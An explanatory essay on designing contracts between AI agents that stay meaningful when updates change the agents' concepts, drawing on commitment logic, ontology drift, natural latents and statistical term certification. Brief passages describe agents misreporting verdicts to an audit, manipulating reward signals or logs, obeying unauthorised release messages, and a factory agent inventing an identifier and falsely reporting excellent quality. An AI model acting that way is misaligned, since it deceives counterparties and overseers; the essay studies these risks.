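# Designing agreements between AI agents to survive changes in their concepts

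## How an update can change what an agreement means

An agreement between AI agents is a set of promises that one piece of software makes to another on behalf of the people or companies behind them. For example, a purchasing agent orders parts from a supplier's sales agent, and the two settle price, quality and delivery date without a person reading every message. Many such agents run on a large language model (LLM). *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for the Australian government, defines an LLM-based agent as a language model plus software that lets it repeatedly plan a step, act with the available tools and observe the outcome. A company governs its own agents and can correct any of them, but when agents from different companies deal with each other, failures can arise that no single organisation's controls reach. *From Conversations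 to Commitments* (2026), a design study of dealings between companies' agents, describes how agents exchange proposals, delegate work and reach decisions, with a logistics or compliance agent sometimes joining before anyone approves the purchase. Existing interfaces handle parts of this exchange but leave the shared record of proposals, authority and decisions to each application.

A deal of this kind may run for months, and in that time either agent may receive a new model, further training, or different standing instructions. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) points out that any of these updates can change how an agent uses a term, even when both agents started from the same base model. The paper gives the example of a policy agent that tells an execution agent to flag high-risk cases. If one agent applies "high-risk" to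 any concern and the other only to severe ones, too few or too many cases will be flagged, even though every message arrives and the instruction's wording hasn't changed. Both agents will continue to act as if they were enforcing the same policy.

### What one agent owes another

Chopra and Singh (2015), in *Generalized Commitment Alignment*, write a commitment between agents as C(x, y, r, u), meaning that the debtor x promises the creditor y that if the condition r holds, u will hold. A merchant, Alice, who offers Bob a book for $12 creates C(Alice, Bob, paid($12), delivered(book)). When Bob pays, Alice owes him the book unconditionally. Alice can try to cancel the commitment, and Bob can release her from it. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, use a version with two more slots, one for the time window in which the debtor must act and one for the terms of release.

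Chopra and Singh call two agents misaligned when the creditor infers a commitment that the debtor does not. In the cases they study, this happens because messages cross. For example, Alice cancels her offer of a book while Bob's notice of payment is on its way, so Bob counts on a book that Alice no longer thinks she owes. Chopra and Singh solve this by grouping commitments into transactions and letting a cancellation wipe out the whole transaction. They prove that the agents then become aligned, provided that messages eventually arrive. But their agents share one set of predicates, so "paid" and "delivered" apply to the same events for both. Without that assumption, agents can be misaligned in a different way that better bookkeeping can't fix. They can hold the same formula and have received every message, yet still disagree about whether u has come true.

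An agreement needs an interpreter to decide whether a term applies to a case, including when the parties disagree. The interpreter can be a party, a third agent, a model or a court.

### Categories that move under a fixed word

An ontology is the set of categories and variables in which an agent describes the world. Engineers often write theirs down. In *The Semantic Training Gap*, a paper on AI agents in factories, Chethan (2026) quotes Gruber's standard definition, "an explicit specification of a conceptualization", and gives the example of a temperature sensor on a soldering line that three engineering teams know by three different names. An ontology records that the names refer to one device, and how that device relates to the rest of the line. An LLM comes with no such document, and its categories show mostly in which cases it applies a word to. Agents that have a written ontology can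 still use different versions of it. Chethan found nothing to prevent this on one platform with several agents, so one agent could work from version 1 of the factory's station list while another worked from version 2.

Wang, Schlobach and Klein (2011), in *Concept drift and how to identify it*, divide the meaning of a concept into its label, its intension (the properties that make something an instance of it) and its extension (the set of cases it applies to). Each can drift separately. The label "European Community" changed to "European Union". The intension changed from a union bound by economic treaties to a political one. The extension of "EU country" grew from 25 members to 27 between 2006 and 2007, while the label stayed the same. The parties to an agreement sign the label, but their obligations depend on the extension, so an update to one party's model can change what is owed without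 changing the label.

An ontology change is an update that splits, merges, redraws or drops some of an agent's old categories. The four cases do different damage.

*Rule-based Generation of Diff Evolution Mappings between Ontology Versions* (2010) includes a small product catalogue in which the classes DVD-ROM and CD-RW are merged into "Other". Suppose a seller's agent had promised refunds on CD-RWs only. After the merge, it has no category as narrow as the promise, so it will refund either too much or nothing. If the change is reversed, "Other" splits into three classes, one of which keeps the old label. An agent that had promised a discount on everything under "Other" and goes by the label will then withhold the discount from discs that used to get it. The paper treats splitting as the inverse of merging, which works for categories but less well for the items in them, because merged discs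 can't be sorted again without their old tags or a new inspection of each disc.

An update can keep a category but move its boundary. Suppose a bank's model classed transfers above $10,000 as high-risk, and its successor starts at $8,000. A promise to review every high-risk transfer now covers more transfers, though nobody agreed to the extra work. Most transfers are still classified as before, so spot checks can easily miss this kind of change.

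Finally, a term can stop referring to anything. An entry on the online forum LessWrong describes the "ontological crisis" of an agent whose model of reality changes, giving the example of a believer who loses faith in God and whose goals no longer refer to anything. The entry credits Peter de Blanc with a 2011 method for mapping the old ontology onto the new. In commerce, the failure may be much harder to notice. Chethan describes a factory agent that was asked about defects at the bonding station. It searched for "BOND-1", an identifier that did not exist, found no rows, and reported that quality was excellent. The real station, S4, had the highest defect rate on the line that week. The model had made up the identifier, but one that an update has retired could fail in the same way. A promise of "no defects at BOND-1" would then count as kept, because no defects could be recorded under that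 identifier.

### The anonymised records

This invented example illustrates all the mechanisms below. Agent A sells agent B 10,000 records about people and promises that they are "anonymised". At signing, both agents apply the word to any record without a name or other explicit identifier. B is then updated to a new model, which can identify the person in 400 of the records by combining fields that are harmless individually, such as a postcode, an occupation and the date of an operation.

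AI agents can identify people from anonymous data. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents a small, noisy sample of one person's film ratings and asked which of 1,000 anonymous rating histories belonged to that person. With only two films in the sample, GPT-5 found the right history 79.2% of the time, compared with 56.0% to 60.2% for a purpose-built algorithm and 53.3% for Claude 4.5. More relevant to B, agents can also identify people as a by-product of other work. In a separate test, Claude 4.5 linked data to the correct individual in 16 of 20 cases where the task was innocent and nobody had asked for a name.

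The records have not changed since delivery, but B now distinguishes two meanings of "anonymised", "no names attached" and "cannot be identified". All 10,000 records A delivered meet the first definition. Only 9,600 meet the second, and under that definition the other 400 are defective and may be a legal liability for B.

Saying that the update changed the meaning of the promise is only one way to describe what happened. Ko and colleagues note that it was always possible to identify people in stripped data, though it took expertise, tailored algorithms and a lot of manual work. So the two readings never quite matched, but the parties had never needed to choose between them. If so, there may be no original meaning to preserve, and a mechanism that claims to preserve it will in practice choose one of the two readings for the parties. Whether a person "cannot be identified" also depends on who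 is trying and with what tools. Under that reading, the number of good records may keep falling as other models improve, even if neither A nor B updates again.

### Honest change, new goals and breach

Suppose B refuses to pay for the 400 records. A sees only the refusal, and quite different things could lie behind it.

B's concepts may have changed honestly, so that it still aims to carry out the deal but now classifies those 400 records differently. "Honest" here means that B would classify a record the same way whether that earned or cost it money, and implies nothing about an inner life. Or B's goals may have changed. In that case it classifies all 10,000 records exactly as before, but the update has made it less inclined to keep deals, or its owner now prefers a cheaper supplier. Neither change is itself a breach, which is a party's failure to do what it owes. The clearest breach is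 a failure by the party's own reading of the agreement, as when B classifies every record as anonymised and still doesn't pay. New goals make breach more likely, but an agent with new goals may still keep its word.

The practical way to tell an honest change in B's concept from a self-serving one is to look at B's verdicts where the new meaning works against its interests. If B calls the 400 records identifiable when the invoice arrives, it should also restrict access to them and not sell them on as anonymous. Such consistency is decent evidence of an honest change, though a careful cheat could accept those restrictions when the sum in dispute is large enough. Statistical tests of agreement don't remove the problem. The protocol of Schoenegger and colleagues explicitly assumes that agents report the verdicts they act on, rather than verdicts chosen for the audit.

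An ontology change can upset a promise that was feasible and that both sides understood the same way when it was made. This differs from what Tang and colleagues call an empty promise, which nothing in the agent's tools or runtime could have carried out even when it was made. For example, a chatbot might say "I will remind you tomorrow" when it runs only if the user writes. Failures of this kind appeared in 45.9% of responses from four small open-weight models that had no tools and no information about their own runtime, and in 4.4% of responses from a frontier model.

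The other similar case is release, where the creditor frees the debtor from a promise. If B agrees to take the 400 records as they are, A has not broken the agreement. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested current models in a scripted workplace chat and found that they handled release badly. Smaller models kept promises that the creditor had already released. Larger models and those that reason before answering dropped promises when anyone told them directly that they no longer had to keep them, and nearly all models obeyed a bystander who reinstated a promise. So A cannot rely much on a message reading "B accepts the new definition" until it has checked that the sender was entitled to accept.

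### Four ways to hold an agreement steady

The parties can name one model version, a pinned snapshot, as interpreter for the life of the agreement, and its verdicts stand however much their own models change. They can do this with a choice-of-model clause, which names the model that will read the contract before any dispute arises. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), who coined the term in *Generative Gap Filling*, think a clause that names a model without a version should extend to its successors, so parties who want a frozen model must say so in the clause. A snapshot from before B's update would presumably pass all 10,000 records.

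Two agents can fix the meaning of a term by attaching a shared example set to it. This is a list of cases with agreed verdicts, such as whether a particular record counts as anonymised. Certification then tests statistically whether the agents' verdicts on the term differ no more often than an agreed limit. Either agent may update, provided it still sorts the cases the same way.

Renegotiation lets the meaning of an agreement change, provided both parties consent. A re-ratification trigger names an event, such as a major update, after which both must confirm the agreement or bargain over it again. A fallback rule governs disputed cases in the meantime or if the talks fail. Schoenegger and colleagues use "renegotiation" more narrowly, for a procedure in which one agent adopts the other's reading of a term. Here the parties may also change the price or walk away. A and B would need a new agreement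 on what "anonymised" covers and who bears the loss on the 400 records.

The parties can also limit the agreement's duration with a sunset clause, which ends it on a set date or when a set condition is met, unless they renew it. The clause limits how long a changed meaning can bind anyone, but it doesn't keep the meaning stable. If the deal had expired before B's update, the new reading would have affected only the next contract and any duties that continue after delivery.

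These approaches can be combined, and they can be compared on the same criteria, including how much work they take to set up and maintain. An example set takes most of its work before signing, whereas a snapshot is easy to specify but requires somebody to keep an old model running for years. Renegotiation takes more work each time it is triggered.

Mechanisms also differ in which changes they survive. A mechanism may cope when a term's boundary moves but fail when the term no longer refers to anything. It may also fail because part of the mechanism itself has changed. A pinned snapshot, for instance, is exposed to version drift, in which the provider changes how it serves the same model under the same name, and to product drift, in which the provider replaces, redirects or retires the model behind the name.

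An update can also let one agent exploit the other. By the time B updates, A may already have spent heavily on cleaning records to B's specification. If the update forces them to renegotiate, B can demand a discount it could not have got at the outset, because A's work is worth little to any other buyer. Economists call this hold-up, which means using a forced renegotiation to extract better terms from a partner who has already invested in the deal. The risk is greater here than in most human contracts because B, or the company that runs it, may be able to choose when to update.

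## When an old term can be translated into new concepts

An agent that has changed its categories but still means to keep a promise must work out what the promise now requires. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) studies this problem for a single agent with a goal. In its example, an agent that knows classical physics has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, specified through the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, its new ontology may not include atoms, and the goal applies to nothing until someone translates it.

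### Mapping new states back to old ones

The agent's goal is a utility function U that assigns a number to every state of its old ontology, O₀. De Blanc keeps U unchanged and looks for a map φ from the new ontology, O₁, to O₀. To value a new state, the agent translates it into old terms with φ and then applies U, so its goal in the new ontology is the composite U∘φ. The map is stochastic, so it may send a new state to one old state with probability 0.7 and to another with probability 0.3. The new state's value is then the weighted average of the two old states' utilities.

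De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, so that renaming states makes no difference. If the models are identical apart from the names, φ should match each state with its counterpart, and if they are nearly identical, φ should come close to such a matching. He expects the two models to be similar because both describe the same reality.

To choose φ, de Blanc restricts himself to models with a finite number of hidden states. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a matrix A gives the probabilities of each sensor reading in each state. He adds a map in the other direction, φ⁻¹, which need not be a true inverse, and asks each model to simulate the other as well as it can:

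- Start in a state of O₁, translate it into O₀, predict the effect of action x there, and translate the result back. The answer should be close to what O₁ predicts by itself, so φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ ≈ T₁ˣ for every action. The same should hold with the two ontologies swapped.
- The models should also expect similar sensor readings, so A₀φ ≈ A₁ and A₁φ⁻¹ ≈ A₀. (The formula as printed puts both maps into these sensor terms, which doesn't fit the sizes of the matrices, but the surrounding text makes the intention clear.)

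De Blanc measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how poorly one probability distribution approximates another. He adds up the mismatches and searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total.

De Blanc's worked example is an agent in a corridor that it believes has four cells. The agent can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. To map the new cells to the old ones, de Blanc ran a hill-climbing search, which keeps making small changes that improve the score, and kept the best of ten runs. In the resulting map, new cells 1 and 2 correspond to old cells 1 and 2, and new cells 4 and 5 correspond to old cells 3 and 4. New cell 3, in the middle, corresponds to old cell 2 with probability 0.503 and to old cell 3 with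 probability 0.496. The translated goal gives the new right end a value of 1 and every other cell 0, as most people would expect.

This goal was easy to translate because the sensors distinguish the ends. If the agent had instead promised to leave a crate in the third cell of four, the same map would give new cell 4 a value of 1 and the middle cell a value of 0.496. An agent maximising utility can use a value of 0.496, but a creditor wants to know whether the crate has arrived. De Blanc notes that translating from one ontology to the other and back nearly recovers the original information. This overstates the recovery of the middle cell, which comes back as itself with a probability of only 0.276.

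### Two parties with two maps

A single agent can use whichever map it finds, but two agents with an agreement may each compute their own. De Blanc's method has no rule for deciding whose map is binding.

Two agents could easily end up with different maps even if they have the same pair of ontologies, because de Blanc's search found several local optima, which are solutions that no small change improves. In practice they will rarely have the same pair, because they update at different times and to different models. The method also assumes that sensors and actions stay fixed, and de Blanc leaves open what to do when they change. Agents from two companies will usually have different sensors and actions from the start.

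If the parties agreed to use the map with the lowest total mismatch, either could reopen a settled question by searching longer for a better map, and de Blanc says his method is not computationally tractable for large ontologies. To check the other side's score, each party would also need the other's model, which companies are unlikely to hand over. A low score also wouldn't settle the case of the crate in the middle cell, where the best map is almost evenly split. The parties would need a rounding rule, and each would prefer the rule that favours it.

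Another proposal is to avoid translation and always evaluate goals in the original ontology. The agent may learn any new model, but it assigns value only in terms of the concepts it started with. A milder version lets the agent restate its goals in the new ontology, but only once it has a mapping under which the old and new concepts give the same answers to questions of value. Applied to an agreement, this approach resembles naming a fixed model as the agreement's reader.

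Describing new facts in the old categories still requires φ. The four-cell ontology has no entry for a crate in the extra stretch of corridor that would form a fifth cell. The proposal works smoothly for the anonymised records because the old reading stays in force. That protects A, but B has to accept a verdict that it knows is based on an incomplete picture.

De Blanc also considers defining goals on the agent's raw inputs, since the set of possible inputs doesn't change when the ontology does. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, does this by maximising the values in its reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because a reward signal is only a proxy for what people want changed in the world, and the agent may manipulate it. A contract that defines "delivered" only as a scan appearing in a log has the same problem. The definition will survive any update, but whoever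 controls the log can add a scan without delivering anything.

### Which concepts are sure to translate

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask what conditions a concept must meet for an agent to know that it will translate into another agent's concepts, without knowing what those concepts are. The parties to an agreement need something close to this, since neither knows what the other's next model will look like.

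Suppose that agents A and B each have a probabilistic model, M_A and M_B, of the same two observables, X₁ and X₂. These might be the detailed states of two separate regions of a gas. Each agent explains them with a latent variable, a quantity that it infers rather than observes, written Λ_A for A and Λ_B for B. The theory uses three conditions:

- Agreement on observables: the models assign the same probability to every outcome, so P[X = x | M_A] = P[X = x | M_B] for all x. They may disagree about everything else.
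- Mediation: the latent explains everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common. Once an agent knows Λ, X₁ tells it nothing more about X₂, so P[X₁, X₂ | Λ] = P[X₁ | Λ] · P[X₂ | Λ]. The bias of a die mediates between its rolls in this way.
- Redundancy: each observable is enough to fix the latent by itself, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. For instance, any small patch of a photograph of a bike may be enough to tell the bike's colour.

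A natural latent satisfies both mediation and redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any region of moderate size gives nearly the same temperature, so temperature is redundant. Once the temperature is known, the detailed state of one region gives almost no further information about the state of a distant one, so temperature also mediates.

Their first theorem is that a mediator determines every redundant variable. Once the value of a mediator Λ is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent. If an agent can read another variable Λ′ off either X₁ or X₂, the two readings f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are then independent too. But the readings always agree, and two independent quantities can always agree only if both are constant. Each value of Λ therefore allows just one value of Λ′, so Λ′ is a function of Λ.

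If A's latent is natural, A can therefore be sure that the latent is a function of whatever mediator B uses. If both agents' latents are natural over the same observables, each is a function of the other. The agents then don't have to decide whose map is binding, because the two maps are inverses.

The second theorem is that only natural latents carry this guarantee. When the agents agree on the observables and both latents mediate, A's latent is certain to be a function of B's, whatever latent B uses, if and only if A's latent is natural. The "if" half follows from the first theorem. For the other half, B could use X₁ itself as its latent, since X₁ trivially accounts for anything it shares with X₂. B could equally use X₂. A's guarantee has to cover both choices, so A's latent must be redundant, meaning that it is a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone.

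A reader commenting on *Natural Latents* on the forum LessWrong pointed out that the second theorem needs the assumption that A's latent mediates. Without it, a constant would qualify, since a constant is a function of anything. Similarly, a contract term that never varies would translate perfectly into every ontology, but it wouldn't commit either agent to anything. Under the theorem, a term that isn't a natural latent may still happen to translate into B's actual next model, but A can't count on that in advance.

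Real quantities satisfy the conditions only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell use ε_med for how much dependence between the observables the mediator leaves unexplained, measured as a KL divergence. They use ε_red for the uncertainty (entropy) that remains about the redundant variable after an agent has seen one observable. An agent that knows the mediator then has at most ε_med + 2ε_red of entropy left about the redundant variable.

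They work this out for a coin of unknown bias. Carol flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The coin's bias explains everything the batches have in common, so ε_med is zero. One batch nearly always shows which side won in the other, and the average uncertainty left is 0.058 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. By the theorem, knowing the bias then leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side won. Most of the uncertainty comes from coins very close to fair.

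### Writing terms on what several observations can fix

The first theorem requires the term to be redundant, meaning that each of several separate observations is enough to determine it. It also requires the updated agent's concepts to mediate, meaning that they fully explain why those observations go together. When both conditions hold, the updated model must contain the term. The parties can choose a redundant term, though they can't control how B's next model will divide up the world.

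Once the event has happened, the parties don't need a translation if every observation settles the term, because they can just look. Before then, by the theorem, an updated agent's own concepts still contain what it needs to predict whether an action will count as performance. A comment under *Natural Latents* describes a similar use, in which people estimate a quantity they care about from an AI's latent without seeing the observables.

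"Delivered" does well on this test. The carrier has a scan with a time and location, the buyer has a stock count, and the loading bay may have a camera. Suppose half of all shipments arrive, and the scan and the stock count are each wrong 1% of the time. Each source then leaves 0.081 bits of uncertainty about delivery. If B's new concepts fully explain why the sources agree, the theorem caps B's uncertainty at about 0.16 bits, which for a yes-or-no question means at most 8% wrong answers. The scan's 1% error rate is better than that guarantee, so a court would still look at the scan. The bound is useful as assurance that B still has the concept of delivery after the update.

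Wentworth and Lorell's error bound grows with the number of observables, so adding sources can weaken it. They address this for 1,000 die rolls by treating them as two batches of 500. The parties to a contract could likewise put all the carrier's evidence in one bundle and all the buyer's in another, and check that either bundle is enough on its own.

An old term is also easier to translate if the fact it describes lasts. Wentworth and Lorell describe a system in which part of the state almost certainly stays the same over some period while the rest gets thoroughly mixed up. The part that lasts is then approximately a natural latent between the start and the end. If a crate has arrived, that is still true six months later, when an updated agent or an auditor checks. "In stock at noon" is harder to recover unless somebody recorded it at the time.

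Coarse terms tend to be safer than precise ones. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) considers two people who each see a long run of rolls of the same die. The exact bias explains everything their runs have in common, but however long the runs are, the second adds about half a bit to what the first reveals about the bias, because doubling the data halves the variance of the estimate. For the cruder question of which side came up more often, the figure was only 0.058 bits. By the same logic, a term such as "fewer than 5% of the crates are damaged" should survive an update better than a price tied to the exact damage rate, provided that few shipments have damage rates close to 5%.

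How well "anonymised" translates depends on which of its two readings the parties write down. "No names attached" translates about as well as any term can, because A can scan its own copy of the file, B can scan the copy it received, and either scan settles the matter. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* finds that, for noisy measurements with a normal distribution, the cost of a concept that explains everything two views share rises as the views become more alike, then drops to zero when they are identical. Two copies of a file can be identical, though physical measurements almost never are.

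"Cannot be identified" fails the test. The answer depends on who is searching, so inspecting the file can't settle it. A failed attempt by A's model is little evidence of what B's model could do, though a successful attempt does settle the matter for that record. B's update has also ended the agreement on observables here. A predicts that B will fail if it tries to identify the people in the 400 records, and B predicts that it will succeed. They still agree on whether the file contains names.

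The parties could replace "anonymised" with a counting rule, for example that every combination of postcode, occupation and operation date in the table must occur in at least ten records. Any competent model will get the same counts from the same table. But the rule ignores any field that nobody thought to list, and a later model may identify people through those fields. B would get a more stable term that protects less of what it wanted.

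### Where the guarantee runs out

The theorems allow for small errors in mediation and redundancy, but they require the two models to make identical predictions about the observables. Wentworth and Lorell had already shown why near-agreement isn't enough, in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024). Suppose a channel carries a million bits. A is almost certain that the output copies the input, B is almost certain that the two are unrelated, and each gives the other's view a probability of 1 in 2⁵⁰. The KL divergence between their models is only about 50 bits in either direction. Yet the whole million-bit message is very nearly a natural latent for A, while the natural latent for B is empty because B sees nothing that the input and output share.

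About 50 bits of evidence are enough to turn one model into the other, so a small update can remove the natural latent that a term depends on. Suppose B learns from a short fault report that the warehouse has been logging random stock counts for months. B can then no longer learn anything about delivery from the stock count, and the term loses one of the two sources that made it redundant.

Some readers of the counterexample doubted that this is a flaw. One noted that a short paper reporting a decisive experiment can rightly change how researchers divide up a whole system. The same reader suggested that a realistic agent would keep the two hypotheses apart, each with its own concepts, rather than look for a single latent over a blend of them. Wentworth and Lorell allow that the two models are intuitively very different and that KL divergence may be the wrong measure of closeness. These are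 fair points about how an agent ought to learn, but they don't help a creditor whose term no longer has a basis in the debtor's concepts, even if the debtor was right to change its mind.

Wentworth and Lorell have made some progress on a repair. They can build a different latent by resampling, which means redrawing each observable from its distribution given the others. In the example, the agents' resampled latents still differ by about a million bits, but the agents agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implies about the channel. A general bound followed a month later, but they called it mediocre because it gets worse as the number of variables grows. In the comments under *Natural Latents*, they add that a version based on Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction, tolerates approximate agreement.

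*A Robust Natural Latent Over a Mixed Distribution Is Natural* (2024) shows that if a latent is approximately natural over a weighted mixture of several models, and stays so when the weights change, it is approximately natural in each model separately. Before signing an agreement, two companies could use this result to check a proposed term with models from several providers. The check would cover only the models in the mixture, which wouldn't include models released later.

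Many useful terms have no natural latent behind them. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* (2026) shows that a little noise can eliminate an exact one. Two people see the same random bit, except that 1% of the time a fresh coin flip replaces the second person's copy. The information they share falls only from 1 bit to 0.955 bits, but the amount that both can extract with certainty falls from 1 bit to zero. For noisy measurements with a normal distribution, no informative exact natural latent exists, and the best compromise between the two kinds of error leaves about a fifth of a bit of each. Drafters can tolerate some of this error, since the first theorem requires only that the term be redundant, and a coarse term can come close. The more serious problem, raised by a reader of *Natural Latents*, is that people often care about things that ordinary sensors don't come close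 to determining. Contracts are full of terms that probably have this problem, such as "high-risk" and "reasonable care".

The mathematics is also unfinished. The theorems cover deterministic latents, which a single observation determines at least approximately. Stochastic latents meet a weaker condition: a second observation adds no information about the latent beyond the first, but neither has to determine it. Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof that an approximate stochastic natural latent always implies a deterministic one, then withdrew it, and *Natural Latents* now carries a note that the problem is open. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found an error in a related proof about resampling. Lorell (2025) repaired that result in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* by using a different measure of error, but Lorell and Wentworth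 weren't sure whether to adopt the new measure throughout.

*Alfred Harwood's Shortform* describes a numerical search by Harwood and Gillen for the best deterministic latents in one family of distributions. The best latent was a copy of one observable when the two observables were closely correlated, and a constant when they were nearly independent. In a contract, copying one observable corresponds to defining "delivered" as whatever the carrier's log records. That may well be the most stable definition available, but de Blanc's objection applies again, because the carrier can edit its log.

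The theory doesn't show how to apply any of this to today's agents. The theorems are about Bayesian agents with explicit latent variables, and an LLM doesn't come with a list of its latents or proof that they mediate. When a commenter on *Natural Latents* asked about safety applications, the reply on behalf of both authors was that anyone applying the work directly to LLMs is probably "very deeply confused". That seems right for the guarantee about future models. It applies less to the drafting advice, because two companies can compare a scan with a stock count whatever is going on inside their agents.

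Even where a translation exists, the parties have to find it. Wentworth and Lorell concede that agents still have to do the hard work of identifying which words refer to natural latents, and over which parts of the world. The translation also depends on B's latent, which A can't see. If B says that under its new concepts the crate doesn't count as delivered, A has only B's word for what those concepts imply. Redundancy helps in a way the theorems don't mention, because A can compare B's answer with its own source. This works only if different parties control the sources. If B owns the scanner, the stock system and the camera, the mathematics is the same, but A can't catch a false report.

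## Fixing terms by shared examples and tests

Two companies that can't inspect each other's models can still put the same cases to both agents and compare the answers. Schoenegger and colleagues build their certification protocol on this idea. Following the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, they identify a term's meaning with the pattern of an agent's responses to observable cases. The agents only have to give the same answers often enough, so their internal concepts may differ, and nobody has to show that a term is a natural latent.

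### How certification works

The parties first need a pool of events, which are cases that both agents can observe, such as transactions, images or posts. Each event has a public identifier, so nobody can later dispute which case a verdict referred to. Free-text names aren't enough, because agents may use several names for one thing, as Chethan found with a factory station.

For each term, both agents judge a sample of events. An agent can assent (the term applies), dissent (it doesn't) or return a neutral verdict. Every verdict goes into a public ledger that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones, so an outside auditor can redo the whole calculation. The protocol then takes three counts for each term:

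- n, the number of events on which at least one agent took a position
- k, the number on which both did
- c, the number of those k events on which one agent assented and the other dissented

The observed contradiction rate is p̂ = c/k. Since the true rate may be higher than the rate in a sample, the protocol calculates the Wilson upper bound, a standard estimate of how high the true rate could plausibly be:

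u = [p̂ + z²/2k + z·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/k + z²/4k²)] / (1 + z²/k)

Here z depends on the confidence level and is 1.645 for 95%. A term passes if u is at most the agreed limit, τ, and the coverage, k/n, is at least an agreed minimum. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest a τ of 2% to 5% for safety-critical work and 10% to 20% for exploratory work.

Terms that pass form the certified core. The agents may use only those terms in any decision on which they must agree. They can still use the others for exploration and low-stakes messages.

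Neutral verdicts are a weakness of this protocol if the parties want to use it for contracts. The coverage floor in the simulations was 10%. Suppose at least one agent takes a position on 590 shipments, both take one on 59 of them, and they never contradict each other. The term passes, although only one agent took a position on the other 531 shipments. If the buyer's agent calls a shipment late and the seller's agent has no view, the companies still disagree about the bill. They would need a much higher floor, or a rule that counts such cases as disagreements.

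In *Semantic Fusion* (Zaichyk, 2026), every agent instead checks its updates against one common ontology, but this assumes the agents already share the terms that testing is supposed to establish.

### What the experiments found

Schoenegger and colleagues first simulated two agents with a vocabulary of six colour terms. Each run used 400 events for testing and another 600 for measuring disagreement afterwards. The limit on disagreement was 5% at 95% confidence. Random noise turned 5% of verdicts neutral and flipped 1% of the rest.

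| How the agents used the terms | Disagreement, all terms | Disagreement, certified terms | Average number of terms certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identically | 2.1% | 2.1% | 3.8 of 6 |
| Differently for some terms | 7.4% | 2.1% | 2.6 of 6 |
| At random | 40.7% | 1.8% | 0.2 of 6 |

The 1.8%, down from 40.7%, describes only five of the 100 runs with random meanings, because the protocol certified no terms in the other 95. The average of 0.2 terms across all 100 runs works out to about four terms in each of those five, so these pairs of agents had probably drawn similar meanings by luck. In the other 95 runs, the protocol correctly indicated that the agents had no common vocabulary, which is useful to know but leaves them with no terms for a contract.

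The first row also shows a drawback, which is that agents with identical meanings lost more than a third of their terms. Noise alone made them contradict each other about 2% of the time, and a modest sample is often too small to show that a 2% rate is below 5%.

A second simulation ran for 50 rounds, and one agent's use of a term changed in round 10. When the agents kept using the old certified core, disagreement rose from 2.2% to 4.6%. That average is still below the 5% limit, so anyone who monitored only the overall rate would have missed the change. In retesting, the agents judge fresh events for each certified term at set intervals, and any term that fails loses its certificate. This removed the changed term and brought disagreement back to about 2%, while the core shrank from 4.4 terms to 3.5. The agents then renegotiated the term by adopting one agent's reading, and the core recovered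 to 4.0 terms.

The only test on language models was small. Schoenegger and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, into two content moderators, training each on 150 examples with a different mix of labels. The test used six terms and 120 scenarios, with a limit of 6% on contradictions. "Benign" passed with no contradictions and "sensitive" with 2%. The other four terms, "harmful", "misleading", "spam" and "escalate", failed.

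On 50 held-out events, disagreement was 5.3% with all six terms and 2.6% with the two certified ones. Two terms and 50 events allow at most 100 comparisons, so if each agent judged each case once, the lower figure rests on one or two contradictions. It also covers easier terms. The agents stopped using the words on which they differed rather than coming to agree on them, and a moderation contract could hardly do without two of those words, "harmful" and "escalate".

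### How many cases a certificate needs

If the agents never contradict each other in k comparisons, the Wilson upper limit on their contradiction rate reduces to u = z²/(k + z²). At 95% confidence, z² is about 2.71, so a 5% limit requires 52 comparisons. The exact binomial bound requires 59, the smallest k at which a term with a true contradiction rate of 5% has less than a 5% chance (0.95ᵏ) of producing no contradictions.

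| Limit on contradictions | Wilson bound | Exact bound | Exact bound per term, 20 terms tested together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 52 | 59 | 117 |
| 1% | 268 | 299 | 597 |

The difference between the first two columns of figures matters because Schoenegger and colleagues present the protocol's soundness as a theorem. It states that if a term passes, its true contradiction rate is within the limit with a probability of at least 95% (or whatever confidence level the parties chose). They say this follows directly from the coverage guarantee of Wilson intervals, but Wilson intervals have no such guarantee. *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (Garthwaite, Moustafa and Elfadaly, 2021) shows that the Wilson method falls short of its stated confidence for some true rates, whereas the exact (Clopper–Pearson) method never does. With 52 comparisons, a term just over the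 5% limit passes 6.9% of the time.

The parties can easily repair this by using an exact bound. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (Thulin, 2013) describes the choice as one between an exact interval that always reaches its stated confidence and a shorter one that reaches it only on average. For a 5% limit, the exact bound requires seven more comparisons, which is little extra work for a certificate that the parties call guaranteed.

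The other difficulty with the theorem is its wording. A 95% test limits how often a bad term passes, not how many of the passing terms are bad. Suppose two agents test 100 terms, and every one has a true contradiction rate just over 5%. About five will pass even the exact test, and all of their certificates will be wrong.

This risk grows with the size of the vocabulary. With 20 such terms, the chance that at least one wrongly passes is 64% if the results are independent. To keep that chance at 5%, the parties can divide the 5% by 20 and test each term at 99.75% confidence. Each term then needs 117 comparisons, or 2,340 for the list. Retesting a failed term also raises the chance that it wrongly passes, so a contract should limit how often a party can do so.

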